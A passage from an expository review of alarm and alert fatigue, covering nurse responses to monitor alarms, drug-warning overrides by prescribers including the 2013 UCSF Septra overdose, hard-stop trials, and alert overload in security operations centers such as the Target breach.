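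In *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nine nurses on a 48-bed unit and recorded 207 responses to alarms. The nurses decided, without further assessment, not to respond to 67% of the alarms they heard from outside the room. The reason they gave most often was reassuring context, such as a medical team already being with the child. They judged that the patient needed a clinical intervention in only 14 of the 207 responses.

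Joshi, van de Mortel and colleagues (2017), in *The heuristics of nurse responsiveness to critical patient monitor and ventilator alarms*, studied a Dutch neonatal intensive care unit where each infant had a private room and critical alarms went to handheld devices that the nurses carried. A camera on each of ten infants' monitors took a picture every five seconds for a total of 2,369 hours, during which there were 5,967 critical alarms. When no nurse was already in the room, one entered within 90 seconds for 26% of alarms. The median response time for those alarms was 55 seconds.

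The 26% response rate to critical alarms leaves out nurses who checked the infant's readings on a screen and decided to stay where they were, and those who arrived after two minutes. Many alarms also ended before anyone could have arrived. The typical low-oxygen alarm lasted 10 seconds and the typical slow-heartbeat alarm 6 seconds.

Each additional 20 seconds an alarm lasted raised the odds that the nurses would respond by 15%. The odds were 47% higher for a slow heartbeat than for low oxygen, and 65% lower for ventilator alarms. Infants with acute problems such as sepsis got more responses than those with chronic lung disease, whose oxygen levels often dipped. Differences between infants accounted for 30% of the variation in responses.

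Of the 56 nurses in the unit who completed a questionnaire, most considered critical alarms clinically relevant, but only 23% said they went straight to the room. The nurses did not feel that they received more alarms than they could handle. This is evidence against overload as the main explanation there, and it suggests that nurses treated alarms as information to weigh rather than orders to act. Many also said they responded faster when parents were present, the opposite of what the cameras in Philadelphia recorded. The Dutch result is self-reported, and nurses may have felt that they ought to hurry when parents were watching.

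### Counting alarms in intensive care

Drew and colleagues stored every alarm from the patient monitors at the 77 adult intensive care beds of the University of California, San Francisco, medical center during March 2013. The monitors generated 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 were audible, or 187 per bed per day. At that rate, a nurse with two patients would hear one about every four minutes.

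Four nurse scientists then checked 12,671 alarms for six dangerous heart rhythms and found 88.8% of them false. These alarms made up only about 3% of the audible ones, and the figure doesn't show how many oxygen or blood pressure alarms were false. One patient produced 45% of the alarms the nurses checked. The electrical signal from this patient's heart was weak in most of the leads (the different views of the heart's activity), so the software missed heartbeats, as it did for the man on the observation unit. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were false too.

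Accuracy varied greatly by type:

| Alarm | Number checked | Share false |
|---|---|---|
| Ventricular fibrillation (the heart quivers and pumps no blood) | 158 | 32% |
| Asystole | 792 | 67% |
| Ventricular tachycardia (a fast rhythm from the lower chambers) | 3,861 | 87% |
| Pause | 2,239 | 88% |
| Accelerated ventricular rhythm (a slower rhythm from the lower chambers) | 4,361 | 95% |
| Ventricular bradycardia (a very slow rhythm) | 1,260 | 97% |

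About two-thirds of the alarms for ventricular fibrillation were true, so a nurse who judged them by the average for all alarms would badly underestimate the danger. But many true alarms needed no treatment. Monitors gave about 3,500 alarms for ventricular tachycardia, not counting those from one patient whose implanted device ended each episode. Only 168 were true, and 12 of those were for episodes that lasted at least 30 seconds, the length at which guidelines recommend treatment, and all 12 were life-threatening.

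Drew and colleagues did not record how nurses responded to any of these alarms. Their count shows that nurses in these units had plenty of reason to become habituated, distrustful or overloaded, but not whether they did.

### What observation cannot show

Both Philadelphia studies, the Dutch study and the San Francisco count are observational. The researchers did not control the number of alarms, which depended on the patients' conditions and the monitors' settings. These factors can also affect response times in other ways. Statistical adjustment can account only for measured factors, and some that probably matter a great deal, such as a nurse's impression that a child looks well, are hard to record.

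Classifying alarms also depends partly on hindsight. In the 2015 study, an alarm counted as actionable if staff acted on it or reviewers thought they should have. An ignored alarm about a problem that resolved itself would usually count as non-actionable, although the nurse could not have known it would resolve. The share of non-actionable alarms therefore overstates how safe it would have been to ignore them at the time.

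These designs also can't separate the three explanations for slower responses, because a delay looks the same on video whether the nurse didn't notice the alarm, didn't believe it or was busy with another patient. Researchers could randomly assign similar patients to one of two sets of alarm limits and compare how quickly nurses respond to the alarms that both sets would trigger.

Finally, true emergencies are too rare in these studies to show how often nurses miss them. The larger Philadelphia study had 50 actionable alarms in 551 hours, and it may not have included any delayed responses to a patient in danger.

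### Ways to reduce the number of alarms

Changing electrodes is the simplest remedy. A dried-out electrode produces a noisy signal that software may mistake for a dangerous rhythm, so some hospital staff have proposed fitting new ones every 24 hours. Drew and colleagues doubt that this would prevent many false rhythm alarms, because their reviewers rated the signal as poor in only 9% of them. Eliminating those alarms would have lowered the share of alarms that were false from 88.8% to about 88%. Many other false alarms came from brief movements, such as toothbrushing, that disturb the signal even from a good electrode. New electrodes could do more to reduce technical alarms about noise or lost contact, but most of those were silent.

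Wider limits and quieter defaults are also easy to introduce, because one decision affects every bed. After the count, the San Francisco hospital silenced its alarms for accelerated ventricular rhythm, since guidelines say that this rhythm needs no treatment. The change should remove more than 4,000 audible alarms a month, but that is only about 1% of the total. Another hospital gave the same alarm its highest level of urgency so that nurses would look at each one. Drew and colleagues saw no reason for staff to have to deal with a loud alarm for a harmless rhythm.

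Wider limits on vital signs carry more risk. Lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 88% prevents alarms about patients who hover at 89%, but it also delays the warning when a patient is slowly getting worse. In 2014, Drew and colleagues were completing a randomized trial of this change combined with a 20-second delay, tracking harm to patients as well as the number of alarms.

Most alarms last only seconds, so a short delay before they sound can eliminate a very large number of them. Drew and colleagues cite an analysis by Welch in which lengthening the delay from 5 to 15 seconds would have cut alarms by 70%. Welch applied the longer delay to stored data, so the analysis could not show how it would have affected patients. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds*, a 2026 study of a Kenyan neonatal unit, reports that 87% of 565,413 alarms lasted 30 seconds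 or less, and a 30-second delay would have silenced nearly all of those.

How long a monitor should wait before sounding an alarm depends on how quickly the condition does harm, as in a refinery. Drew and colleagues calculated that a 10-second delay would have removed 85% of the true alarms for ventricular tachycardia. They rejected a 30-second delay because every episode that lasted that long was a cardiac arrest. For alarms about reduced blood flow to the heart muscle, they recommended a full minute, since 91% of those alarms ended sooner and true cases develop gradually. Joshi and colleagues cite research linking oxygen drops longer than a minute to later death or disability in very premature infants, so a 30-second delay would use up half of that minute. Monitors in their unit already waited 10 seconds before sounding a low-oxygen alarm.

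Before choosing an alarm delay, a unit should find out which of its alarms end without help. *Reducing Alarm Burden in a Level IV Neonatal Intensive Care Unit* reports that 94% of oxygen alarms were low-priority, and that 67% of those resolved without anyone silencing them. The log did not show whether an infant's oxygen had recovered by itself or because a nurse had repositioned the infant or increased the oxygen supply. Only alarms that end without help are safe to delay, so the neonatal team investigated further before treating them all as a nuisance.

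Setting limits for each patient avoids some of the risk of changing them for everyone. One San Francisco patient, like the one in Pelter and Drew's example, had an irregular rhythm that kept the pulse just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody changed the settings, and the monitor averaged 211 alarms an hour over a six-day stay. Raising the limit to 150 and silencing alarms for a rhythm that staff were already treating would have prevented most of them. Nurses had also switched on the monitor's pacemaker setting for only a third of the patients with pacemakers, which led to false rhythm alarms.

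Adjusting every monitor by hand adds to nurses' work. Drew and colleagues want the monitor to suggest a new limit when the same alarm keeps repeating, and to suggest restoring the old one when the patient improves. Otherwise, a limit left at 150 could hide a new problem in a patient whose pulse has returned to 90.

Taking a patient off a monitor removes the useful alarms along with the useless ones. On the Philadelphia ward, 30 to 50% of patients typically had monitors. Children outside intensive care can generate up to 152 alarms a day each, and as few as 1% of those may be important. Stopping monitoring for one such child could spare nurses about 150 useless alarms a day, but they would also lose one or two important ones. Fewer important alarms should be lost if doctors stop monitoring the children at least risk, but fewer useless ones might be prevented too, since alarms are very unevenly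 distributed. One child in the 2015 study had 1,430 alarms in five hours, compared with a median of 75 per filming session. Adjusting that child's monitor would have prevented more alarms than removing several quiet ones.

### Whether fewer alarms lead to better responses

Most of these figures are counts of alarms, and alarm counts are no better a measure of safety in hospitals than in refineries. Some studies measured more than the number of alarms.

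Philips' *Time series evaluation of improvement interventions to reduce alarm notifications* (2026) summarizes a 2020 study by Pater and colleagues at a children's hospital. Initial alarm notifications fell 68%, from 71 to 22 per monitored bed per day. Calls for the medical emergency team and transfers to intensive care did not change. This offers some reassurance that the hospital did not silence important alarms, but it also means patients did not visibly benefit on those measures. Philips, which sells patient monitors, also mentions greater satisfaction among nurses and faster, more appropriate responses. The study followed one hospital over time, so other changes there could have affected the results.

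Even large changes in outcomes would be hard to detect. In the San Francisco units, 3.7% of patients had a cardiac or respiratory arrest during the month. To detect a reduction of one-fifth, a trial with the usual statistical standards would need about 9,000 patients in each of two groups, and enrolling both would take more than three years of admissions to those five units. Many arrests are unrelated to missed alarms, so even a very successful remedy might reduce arrests by less than that. Response time is easier to study, but the results are useful only if researchers look at alarms that matter.

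In *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018) randomly assigned 30 nurses and nursing assistants to care for mannequins in a simulated ward, with either default alarm settings or settings adjusted to the patient. Participants also had other tasks, such as calling the pharmacy and giving pain medicine. The default settings produced 18 alarms and the adjusted settings 11. Participants with the default settings dealt with 68.9% of the alarms, compared with 86.7% for those with the adjusted settings, who also made fewer errors and reported less workload.

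The adjustment removed seven non-actionable alarms, so both groups had the same eight actionable ones. On average, people with default settings dealt with about 12 alarms and those with adjusted settings with 9 or 10. Since both averages are above eight, people in either group could have answered every actionable alarm, and the higher percentage doesn't show that anyone missed fewer important ones. The lower error rate, 2.6% instead of 9.5% of the alarms they addressed, is better evidence of a benefit. But the researchers ran the two conditions in different weeks, and two-thirds of the participants were assistants, not registered nurses.

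Training can also change responses without necessarily reducing alarms. In *Effectiveness of application of a manual for improvement of alarms management*, researchers classified how intensive care nurses handled alarms before and after receiving a manual. An effective response meant checking the type of alarm, interpreting the signs, and either dealing with the cause or telling a doctor. Silencing the alarm without investigating, ignoring it or responding late counted as ineffective. Effective responses rose only from 38.9% to 46.9%, so more than half were still ineffective. Because the study only compared responses before and after, nurses may also have behaved better because someone was watching.

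Recent reviews do not settle which remedy works best. *The Impact of Frequent Alarm Exposure on Intensive Care Nurses* (Bråberg, Vesterlund and colleagues, 2026) summarizes 13 studies from 2015 to 2025. The studies link alarms to headaches, exhaustion, anxiety and interrupted work, and in one of them 93% of nurses said that alarm fatigue led to silencing or ignoring alarms. The review included studies regardless of quality and excluded those mainly about managing alarms, so it covers the burden on nurses rather than the effect of remedies. It does mention one study by Bi and colleagues, in which alarm fatigue and false alarms both fell after nurses had training that included setting alarm limits for individual patients. A 2025 review by Michels and colleagues found that few studies observe behavior directly, and that is still the main gap in the evidence for each of these remedies.

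### The Joint Commission's requirements

The 2013 alert was advisory, but the Commission was already considering a binding goal. In 2014 it made alarm safety a National Patient Safety Goal, with further requirements to follow in 2016. In the goal, the Commission recognized that alarm problems "vary greatly among hospitals and even within different units in a single hospital". AAMI (2015) quoted this in a collection of advice for hospitals and added that there was no definitive body of research to make the work simple.

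Hospitals had to work out much of the detail themselves. AAMI Foundation (2016) describes how NCH Healthcare System in Naples, Florida, set up an alarm committee in February 2014 in response to the goal. The chief nursing officer led the committee, and its members came from nursing, respiratory therapy, biomedical engineering, quality and risk management. A vendor representative also sat on it, who would bring technical knowledge but also a commercial interest in some of the solutions.

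Since January 2026 the requirement has been part of a new set of standards, the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025). Goal NPG.01.05.01 reads: "The hospital improves the safety of clinical alarm systems." It has two parts. The hospital must identify "the most important alarm signals to manage", taking into account:

- the views of medical staff and clinical departments
- the risk to patients if an alarm malfunctions or nobody attends to it
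- whether the alarm is needed or adds unnecessarily to noise and alarm fatigue
- the hospital's own history of incidents
- published guidelines and best practices.

The hospital must then establish written policies for those alarms. At a minimum, the policies must cover appropriate settings, when staff may disable alarms or change their limits, and who may set or change limits or turn alarms off. They must also cover how staff monitor and respond to alarms, and how staff check that each alarm is set accurately, works properly and can be detected.

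The rules about who may turn off an alarm address the most frequent cause in the 2013 figures, and the checks on settings and detectability address two others. The requirements also let hospitals concentrate on the most important alarms, which is sensible when a single month can produce 2.5 million. But the goal doesn't limit the number of alarms, and hospitals don't have to show that they have reduced it or measure how long nurses take to respond.

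The Joint Commission is stricter about laboratory results in the same document. Hospitals must set a time limit for reporting a critical test result once it is available, and then evaluate whether staff meet it. A similar rule for the most important alarms would be harder to apply, because the Philadelphia researchers had to film nurses to find out when they responded. Hospitals could start with the few alarms that usually need an immediate response, such as ventricular fibrillation, and record when someone reaches the bedside. Without such measurements, or more complete reports of harm than the Commission had in 2013, no one can tell whether 12 years of alarm goals have made patients safer.

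## Drug warnings that doctors override

When a doctor orders a drug, prescribing software checks the order against the patient's record for documented allergies, possible interactions with other drugs, and doses outside the usual range. Some systems also check for duplicate prescriptions and for drugs that are risky for older patients or people with weak kidneys. If a rule matches, a warning appears on the screen, and the doctor must respond to it before the order goes through. The software records every response, so researchers can study these responses without the cameras they needed to learn how nurses respond to monitor alarms.

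A doctor has to dismiss a drug warning to continue working, whereas a nurse can ignore a bedside alarm by doing nothing. Clicking the warning away unread takes a second or two, which is less time than reading it. The patient's record is usually open on the same screen, so the doctor can often check whether the warning applies. Being able to check limited the cry-wolf effect for Manzey's participants, but a doctor who dismisses a warning unread doesn't make that check.

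### How often doctors override warnings

An influential 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96% of drug safety alerts, according to Ancker and colleagues. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies and found a range of 46 to 96%. Reports from single hospitals mostly fall near the top of that range. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes a Saudi hospital where doctors overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. A study cited by PsychiatryOnline found that the override rate for allergy alerts rose from 83% in 2004 to nearly 88% in 2013. Growing fatigue could explain the rise, as could new alerts that were less useful.

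The 2006 review also found no relationship between the number of alerts in a study and the percentage that clinicians overrode. This is evidence against overload as the main explanation, although the hospitals differed in their software and patients.

### Whether the overrides were justified

Overriding a warning is often the right decision. A patient may have taken the same two drugs together for years, or the doctor may plan to watch for the side effect with blood tests. "Will monitor" and "patients have tolerated before" were the most common reasons in the studies that Poly and colleagues reviewed. In many of these studies, pharmacists or doctors went back to the patients' records and judged whether the overrides were clinically appropriate:

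| Type of warning | Share overridden | Share of those overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy | 46–95% | 63–100% |
| Duplicate drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–95% |
| Kidney function | 74–97% | 27–88% |
| Risk to older patients | 2–87% | 14–57% |

In two 2016 studies of intensive care, reviewers judged 82% of overrides of drug interaction warnings appropriate in one and 0% in the other. The range is so wide that it probably reflects the reviewers' criteria as much as the doctors' decisions. Reviewers within each study usually agreed closely, but that shows only that they applied the same criteria consistently.

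Even when most overrides are appropriate, doctors can also be missing most of the alerts they should accept. In one of the studies, by Straichman and colleagues, doctors overrode 96.2% of alerts, and reviewers judged 84.5% of those overrides appropriate. So out of every 100 alerts, doctors wrongly overrode about 15 and accepted about 4. Even if they were right to accept all 4, they accepted only about one in five of the alerts they should have.

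There is less evidence of harm, since only five of the 23 studies looked for injuries from drugs. Poly and colleagues list an increase after inappropriate overrides in all five. AHRQ PSNet's *Alert Fatigue*, a primer from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, notes that few studies measure harm from alert fatigue. In a study that the agency summarizes elsewhere, antibiotic prescriptions for which staff had overridden a warning were associated with dosing errors, and in many cases the overdose reached the patient and caused symptoms.

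### Repeated warnings for the same patient

Ancker and colleagues found that 112 clinicians accepted fewer reminders about recommended care as the reminders multiplied. They also studied 326,203 allergy and interaction alerts from 2010 to mid-2013, of which the clinicians accepted fewer than 1%. Acceptance was so low that it could hardly fall further, which makes it difficult to find out what lowers it. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of alerts that were repeats went with a drop in acceptance of about 16%. This drop was at least as large as the one for reminders, but it was not statistically significant after adjustment for other factors. As with the reminders, the number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

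Nearly a third of a typical clinician's drug alerts were repeats for the same patient within a year. Clinicians who had overridden the first alert overrode 99.9% of the later ones, while those who had accepted it overrode 58%. Many of the repeat overrides look like consistent judgment rather than inattention, because a clinician who has decided that a combination is safe for a patient has little reason to change her mind when she renews the prescription.

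Ancker and colleagues concluded that their results fit overload (too much uninformative material to sort through) better than fading attention. But these records, like those for the reminders, can't distinguish overload from distrust of repeated alerts. The best support for overload is a chart review they cite, in which the only factor associated with inappropriate overrides was the number of noncritical alerts that arrived at the same time.

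### The 2013 overdose in San Francisco

In 2013 a 16-year-old boy with a rare genetic disease came to the children's hospital of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), for a routine colonoscopy. That evening he took 38½ pills of Septra, a common antibiotic, when he should have taken one.

*Wachter's Digital Doctor Explores the Dark Side of Health IT*, Salber's review of a book about the case, explains how the error arose. A pharmacist asked the resident, a doctor in training, to correct her order to 160 milligrams, the amount in one pill. She typed 160, but the software had kept the unit from her original order, milligrams per kilogram of body weight, so it multiplied 160 by the boy's weight. A total of 38½ pills implies that he weighed about 38.5 kilograms.

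Hospital software warned a resident that a boy's prescription was an overdose, and she dismissed the warning. The pharmacist was also warned and dismissed it too. A robot dispensed the pills, and a nurse working on an unfamiliar ward gave them to the boy. She later recalled thinking he was a good kid for taking them all, according to WGBH's *When Technology and Patient Care Collide* (2016). Hours later he had a seizure and stopped breathing, but he recovered.

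Robert Wachter, a UCSF professor and the author of the book, said in *What Are the Dangers of Alert Fatigue?* that the hospital's doctors received 30,000 of these alerts a month and its pharmacists 160,000. EyeWorld (2017), a magazine for eye surgeons, quotes his account that the resident had dozens of unfinished tasks and assumed this was another alert of no clinical significance. According to AHRQ PSNet, colleagues had advised her to "just ignore the alerts". This suggests that she distrusted the alerts partly because of other people's experience. Her workload probably contributed too, but one case can't show how much.

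Although the staff distrusted the warnings, they trusted the order itself. Nobody who handled the pills asked why a boy needed 38 of them, and Salber thinks the people involved relied more on the computer than on their common sense. Better warnings would have solved only part of this problem. The software could also have refused to carry over the unit, or shown the resident the number of pills before she signed.

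CRICO's *10 fold Dose Error Transferred with Patient Death Results* (2011) describes a similar error with a worse outcome at a rehabilitation facility. A patient's order for digoxin, a heart drug, was for 625 micrograms a day instead of about 62. The pharmacist overrode a warning that this exceeded the maximum daily dose and did not call the doctor, although hospital policy required it. The patient received ten times the intended dose and died.

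### Why useless warnings accumulate

The people who add a warning bear little of the burden it creates. If dismissing one takes five seconds, UCSF's 30,000 monthly alerts took its doctors about 42 hours a month, but no single alert took enough time to seem worth removing. A supplier that leaves out an interaction may be blamed if a patient dies of it, while one that lists a trivial interaction passes the burden on to its customers. Brian Strom, who led a trial of drug warnings in Philadelphia, told HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good* that there are millions of drug interactions and that researchers have proven "very, very few" of them to matter clinically.

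Hospitals also add their own warnings. One hospital was "flooded with suggestions" for alerts when it introduced electronic ordering in 2007, according to Patient Safety Solutions' *ECRI Partnership Whitepaper on Alert Fatigue* (2021). It set up a committee to assess each suggestion and monitor how often clinicians accepted the approved alerts. Hussain (2021), in *Alert fatigue as a consequence of external accountability approaches to patient safety*, attributes alert fatigue to pressure from outsiders who hold hospitals accountable for safety.

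Doctors can click a warning away in a moment, but removing it from the system is harder. An eye doctor told EyeWorld that getting a warning suppressed takes his hospital's analysts significant effort and is sometimes impossible, because much of the drug data comes from outside suppliers whom the hospital can't easily contact. As with refinery alarms, whoever removes a warning can also expect blame if a patient later suffers the harm it described. This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly anecdotal. Nobody seems to have measured how often fear of blame keeps a useless warning in place.

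One option is to leave warnings off unless someone makes the case for them. The Wilmer Eye Institute in Baltimore has done this for more than a decade, and one of its doctors told EyeWorld that he could recall no report there of alert fatigue contributing to harm. This is weak evidence, because a doctor who clicks past a warning may never learn that it mattered.

### Deleting warnings and choosing better ones

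Wachter proposes going through the alerts one by one and deleting those that everybody dismisses. But the override rate alone is a risky guide. Both people who saw the Septra warning dismissed it, which under this rule would have counted towards removing it. Reviews of whether overrides were appropriate are a better guide, and Poly and colleagues suggest starting with types such as duplicate-drug and allergy warnings, where most overrides were justified.

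Deleting irrelevant alerts has shown modest results. Ancker and colleagues cite a study in which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86% after a children's hospital did this, so the share of alerts they accepted doubled from 7% to 14%. But deleting half of all alerts would produce the same change without pharmacists paying more attention, if no one had ever accepted the deleted ones. A better test is whether staff respond to the remaining alerts more often than they did before.

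Alerts can also be more selective from the start. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers warnings about common painkillers from 2020 to 2024, shown only for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted 1,479 of the 2,361 warnings, or 63%. Acceptance stayed between 60% and 66% every year, with no significant trend, so there was no sign of habituation. The warnings were rare, at about 470 a year. Acceptance varied by specialty, from 43% in rheumatology to 96% in emergency care.

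Clinicians accepted 40% of the warnings when the patient had taken such a painkiller before and, by subtraction, about 96% when the patient had not. They may have reasoned that someone who had already tolerated the drug was at less risk, though slow breakdown of the drug can still matter over a long course of treatment. Software could use the same information to withhold some warnings. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* applies this idea to allergy warnings by searching records for evidence that the patient has already taken the drug safely.

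Asking staff how tired they are of alerts can be a misleading way to judge whether these changes work. Some staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* reported less fatigue from poor-quality alerts because they had stopped relying on them, so they would score well on a fatigue questionnaire.

### Hard stops and severity tiers

A tiered system makes warnings more disruptive as the danger increases. The least serious warnings appear as a note on the screen, the middle tier interrupts the doctor and may require a reason for an override, and the top tier, a "hard stop", blocks the order. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a recent review, reports that tiers, required override reasons and software that learns which alerts to suppress have each been shown to be feasible only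 in single-site studies.

When a system requires a reason for overriding a warning, giving one can become just another routine click. *Evaluation of Overridden Drug Utilization Review (DUR) Alerts* counted 93,010 alerts that 73 pharmacists overrode in the last three months of 2024, an average of about 1,270 each. The pharmacists had four buttons to choose from and picked "Clinician Reviewed" for 89.4% of the alerts. Only 1.2% of the overridden interaction alerts had a written explanation. The eye doctor who spoke to EyeWorld always enters "Benefit outweighs risk".

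The evidence on hard stops is better, and it includes evidence of harm. *Evaluating Health Information Technology's Clinical Effects* (Strom and Schinnar, 2011) describes a trial that randomly assigned nearly 2,000 clinicians at two Philadelphia hospitals. It concerned orders combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic from the San Francisco overdose, a combination that greatly increases the risk of bleeding. One group of clinicians could not order the second drug without calling the pharmacy or stating that the antibiotic was to prevent a particular kind of pneumonia. The other group received the usual phone call from a pharmacist about the risk.

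With the hard stop, clinicians did not reorder the drug within ten minutes in 57% of 194 cases, compared with 13.5% of 148 cases in the other group. The effect was greatest in the first three months and then steadily declined, although a difference remained at the end. The 55 clinicians who triggered the hard stop did so about 3.5 times each on average, so overload from this alert is unlikely to explain the decline. They may have got used to it or learned to get around it. Those who could easily avoid the combination may also have stopped ordering it, so that more of the later cases were urgent.

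The hospitals' ethics board had at first questioned whether it was right to withhold the hard stop from half of the clinicians, but it ended the trial early because the hard stop had delayed or prevented treatment for four patients. One patient waited three days for the antibiotic, a critically ill patient never received it as a preventive treatment, and two others went without warfarin for one and three days. The researchers found no resulting infection or clot in the records, and Penn Medicine reported that none of the four came to harm. But only 52 patients had orders that set off the hard stop, so the four made up about 8% of them. The trial did not establish how many bleeds the hard stop prevented, so it can't show whether the benefit outweighed the delays.

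Strom concluded that hospitals should use hard stops "extremely judiciously". His example of a suitable use was blocking an order of isotretinoin, an acne drug that causes birth defects, for a pregnant woman. Extreme overdoses are also good candidates, because blocking an order for 38 pills delays treatment only until the doctor corrects the number, whereas blocking an order over a drug interaction can keep a patient from a drug she needs.

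## Alert overload in security operations centers

A security operations center is the team that watches an organization's computers and network for attacks, often around the clock. Some organizations run their own, and others pay an outside company that watches many customers at once. A doctor who gets a drug warning has just placed the order and usually knows the patient, but an analyst in one of these centers gets an alert about a computer she has never used and has to find out what happened before she can judge it.

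### From a detection rule to a decision

Computers and network equipment record events such as logins, connections and programs starting. A detection rule is a standing search through those records. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) reprints one from SigmaHQ, a public collection that many security teams draw on. The rule matches when someone runs Certutil, a Windows program for managing certificates, with an option that encodes a file as text. Attackers can use this to disguise data they are stealing. Administrators also use it for ordinary reasons, and a note in the rule warns that legitimate use can cause false alarms.

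Suppose the rule matches on an accountant's computer at 2 a.m. The alert joins a queue in a central system that collects alerts and logs from many sources. A first-line analyst opens it and looks up whose computer it is, what started Certutil, whether the file left the network and whether anyone in IT was working on the machine. She then closes the alert or escalates it to a more experienced colleague, who may disconnect the computer. An outside monitoring company often has no authority to disconnect it and can only notify the customer.

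Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* that a closed alert may get no further review. Mistakenly closing an alert can therefore let an attack continue unseen, whereas escalating one unnecessarily wastes a colleague's time.

### The Target breach of 2013

In November 2013, attackers broke into the network of the US retailer Target, reportedly using a password stolen from a refrigeration contractor. They installed software on the cash registers to copy customers' card details. On November 30 they installed a second program on a Target server to move the stolen data out. Target had recently bought a $1.6 million detection tool from the security company FireEye, and the tool detected the second program.

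Riley, Elgin and colleagues (2014) reported in Bloomberg Businessweek that Target's monitoring team in Bangalore got the alert and notified the security operations center in Minneapolis, which did not react. Target began to investigate only on December 12, when the US Justice Department warned it of suspicious card activity. The thieves took about 40 million card numbers and up to 70 million other customer records. FireEye's tool could have deleted the program automatically, but Target's security team had switched that function off.

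In *A "Kill Chain" Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), the majority staff of the US Senate Commerce Committee reconstructed the attack and agreed that Target appeared to have missed several automated warnings. This is not independent confirmation, because the staff worked from press reports and outside analyses. They took their account of the FireEye alerts and the deletion function from the Businessweek article by Riley and colleagues, who had relied largely on unnamed former employees and investigators.

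The staff's timeline puts the first transfer of stolen data on December 2, two days after the first FireEye alerts, so Target had about two days to act before data left its network. *Details of the Target Credit Card Breach* (Schneier, 2014) quotes the Businessweek claim that the alerts of November 30 and December 2 both came before any card data left the network. The timeline clearly supports this only for November 30. The attackers updated their program around midnight on December 2 and sent data out between 10 a.m. and 6 p.m., so the second set of alerts may have come after the first transfer.

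Target's statement is better evidence that people saw the warning, because the company had little to gain by admitting it. A spokeswoman said that "a small amount of their activity was logged and surfaced to our team", which decided that it "did not warrant immediate follow up", according to NDTV's *Target declined to act on early alerts of cyber breach*, a Reuters story.

The claim that the team was suffering from alarm fatigue is an inference. None of these accounts gives the number of alerts the Minneapolis team was receiving or the share that had proved false. Two outside experts told Reuters that Target probably got hundreds of such alerts a day, and that the label on this one, "malware.binary", was too generic to raise concern. Dark Reading's *Target Ignored Data Breach Alarms* quotes the company on the "vast number of technical events" it logs each week, but most logged events never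 become alerts. The Senate staff wrote only that employees could possibly have mistaken the alert for a false alarm if the system sounded often. Schneier blamed Target's incident response.

If Target's statement is accurate, someone read the alert and dismissed it, which fits distrust or misjudgment better than fading attention. Overload could still have made the evaluation hasty.

Distrust probably explains why automatic deletion was off. The two experts said the vast majority of FireEye's customers disabled it because the tool sometimes mistook legitimate data for malware and blocked email and web traffic. Turning it off was reasonable as long as someone acted on the alerts, because a mistaken deletion can interrupt a whole business, whereas a false alert takes up a few minutes of an analyst's time. The attackers also got past other defenses. Target had apparently failed to isolate its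 most sensitive systems from the part of the network that the contractor could reach.

### What analysts mean by a false positive

Security staff call false alarms "false positives", but they don't all mean the same thing by the term. Kokulu and colleagues interviewed 18 members of security operations centers, who complained about the volume of unfiltered alerts but did not regard false positives as a major problem. This surprised other researchers, and Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) tried to explain it in *99% False Positives*, using an online survey of 20 practitioners and interviews with 21 at seven centers.

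Their survey seemed to contradict Kokulu's finding. Fourteen of the 20 respondents agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming, and four did not. One lead analyst said in an interview that 99% of alarms were false positives and that the team still had to look at every one.

Other interviewees drew a distinction that may resolve the conflict. Some alerts are false because the rule is bad or the tool made a mistake. Others are benign triggers, which correctly match their rule but have a harmless explanation. One manager described rules that look for outdated versions of Java, a common software platform with known security holes. The rules always identify the old versions correctly, but many companies knowingly keep them, so analysts get many alerts that nobody acts on. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most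 of what analysts call false positives are benign triggers. Kokulu's participants may therefore have been swamped with useless alerts and still have thought their tools worked properly.

This explanation is plausible, but nobody asked Kokulu's participants about it. The word "most" is also based on practitioners' impressions, mainly one incident responder's, rather than a count. The researchers recruited through their own contacts, and most of the seven centers were British and in the security industry.

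Benign triggers can also be hard to distinguish from false alarms. One customer sold a folding table called a "drop table", and every sale set off an alert for an attack on the company's database, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data. The alert could count as a benign trigger, because the rule matched the words it was written to detect, or equally as a false alarm, because nobody had sent the database a command.

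The two kinds of alert still call for different remedies. A better rule would ignore the table, but no improvement in detection would have helped analysts who lacked information about the organization. One team investigated a flood of unusual network traffic, then learned that the networking team, at the next desks, had installed a new security tool without telling them. Another team was puzzled when a customer's traffic stopped on a Friday, until they realized that the customer kept different working hours.

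Some distrust arose because commercial tools often hide the logic behind an alert, and had little to do with how often alerts were false. The incident responder said he could not have "really high respect" for a tool that didn't show why it had sounded. Analysts respected the rules they had written themselves for a particular customer. Outside companies also have a reason to pass on weak alerts, since their analysts fear looking incompetent or incurring fines if they fail to report a real attack.

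### Four years of alerts at one center

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which has more than 17,000 active users and a security team of nine. The center's network monitoring tool produced 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022, excluding a gap of a few months. The daily average was about 134,000 until August 2020 and about 25,000 from December 2020.

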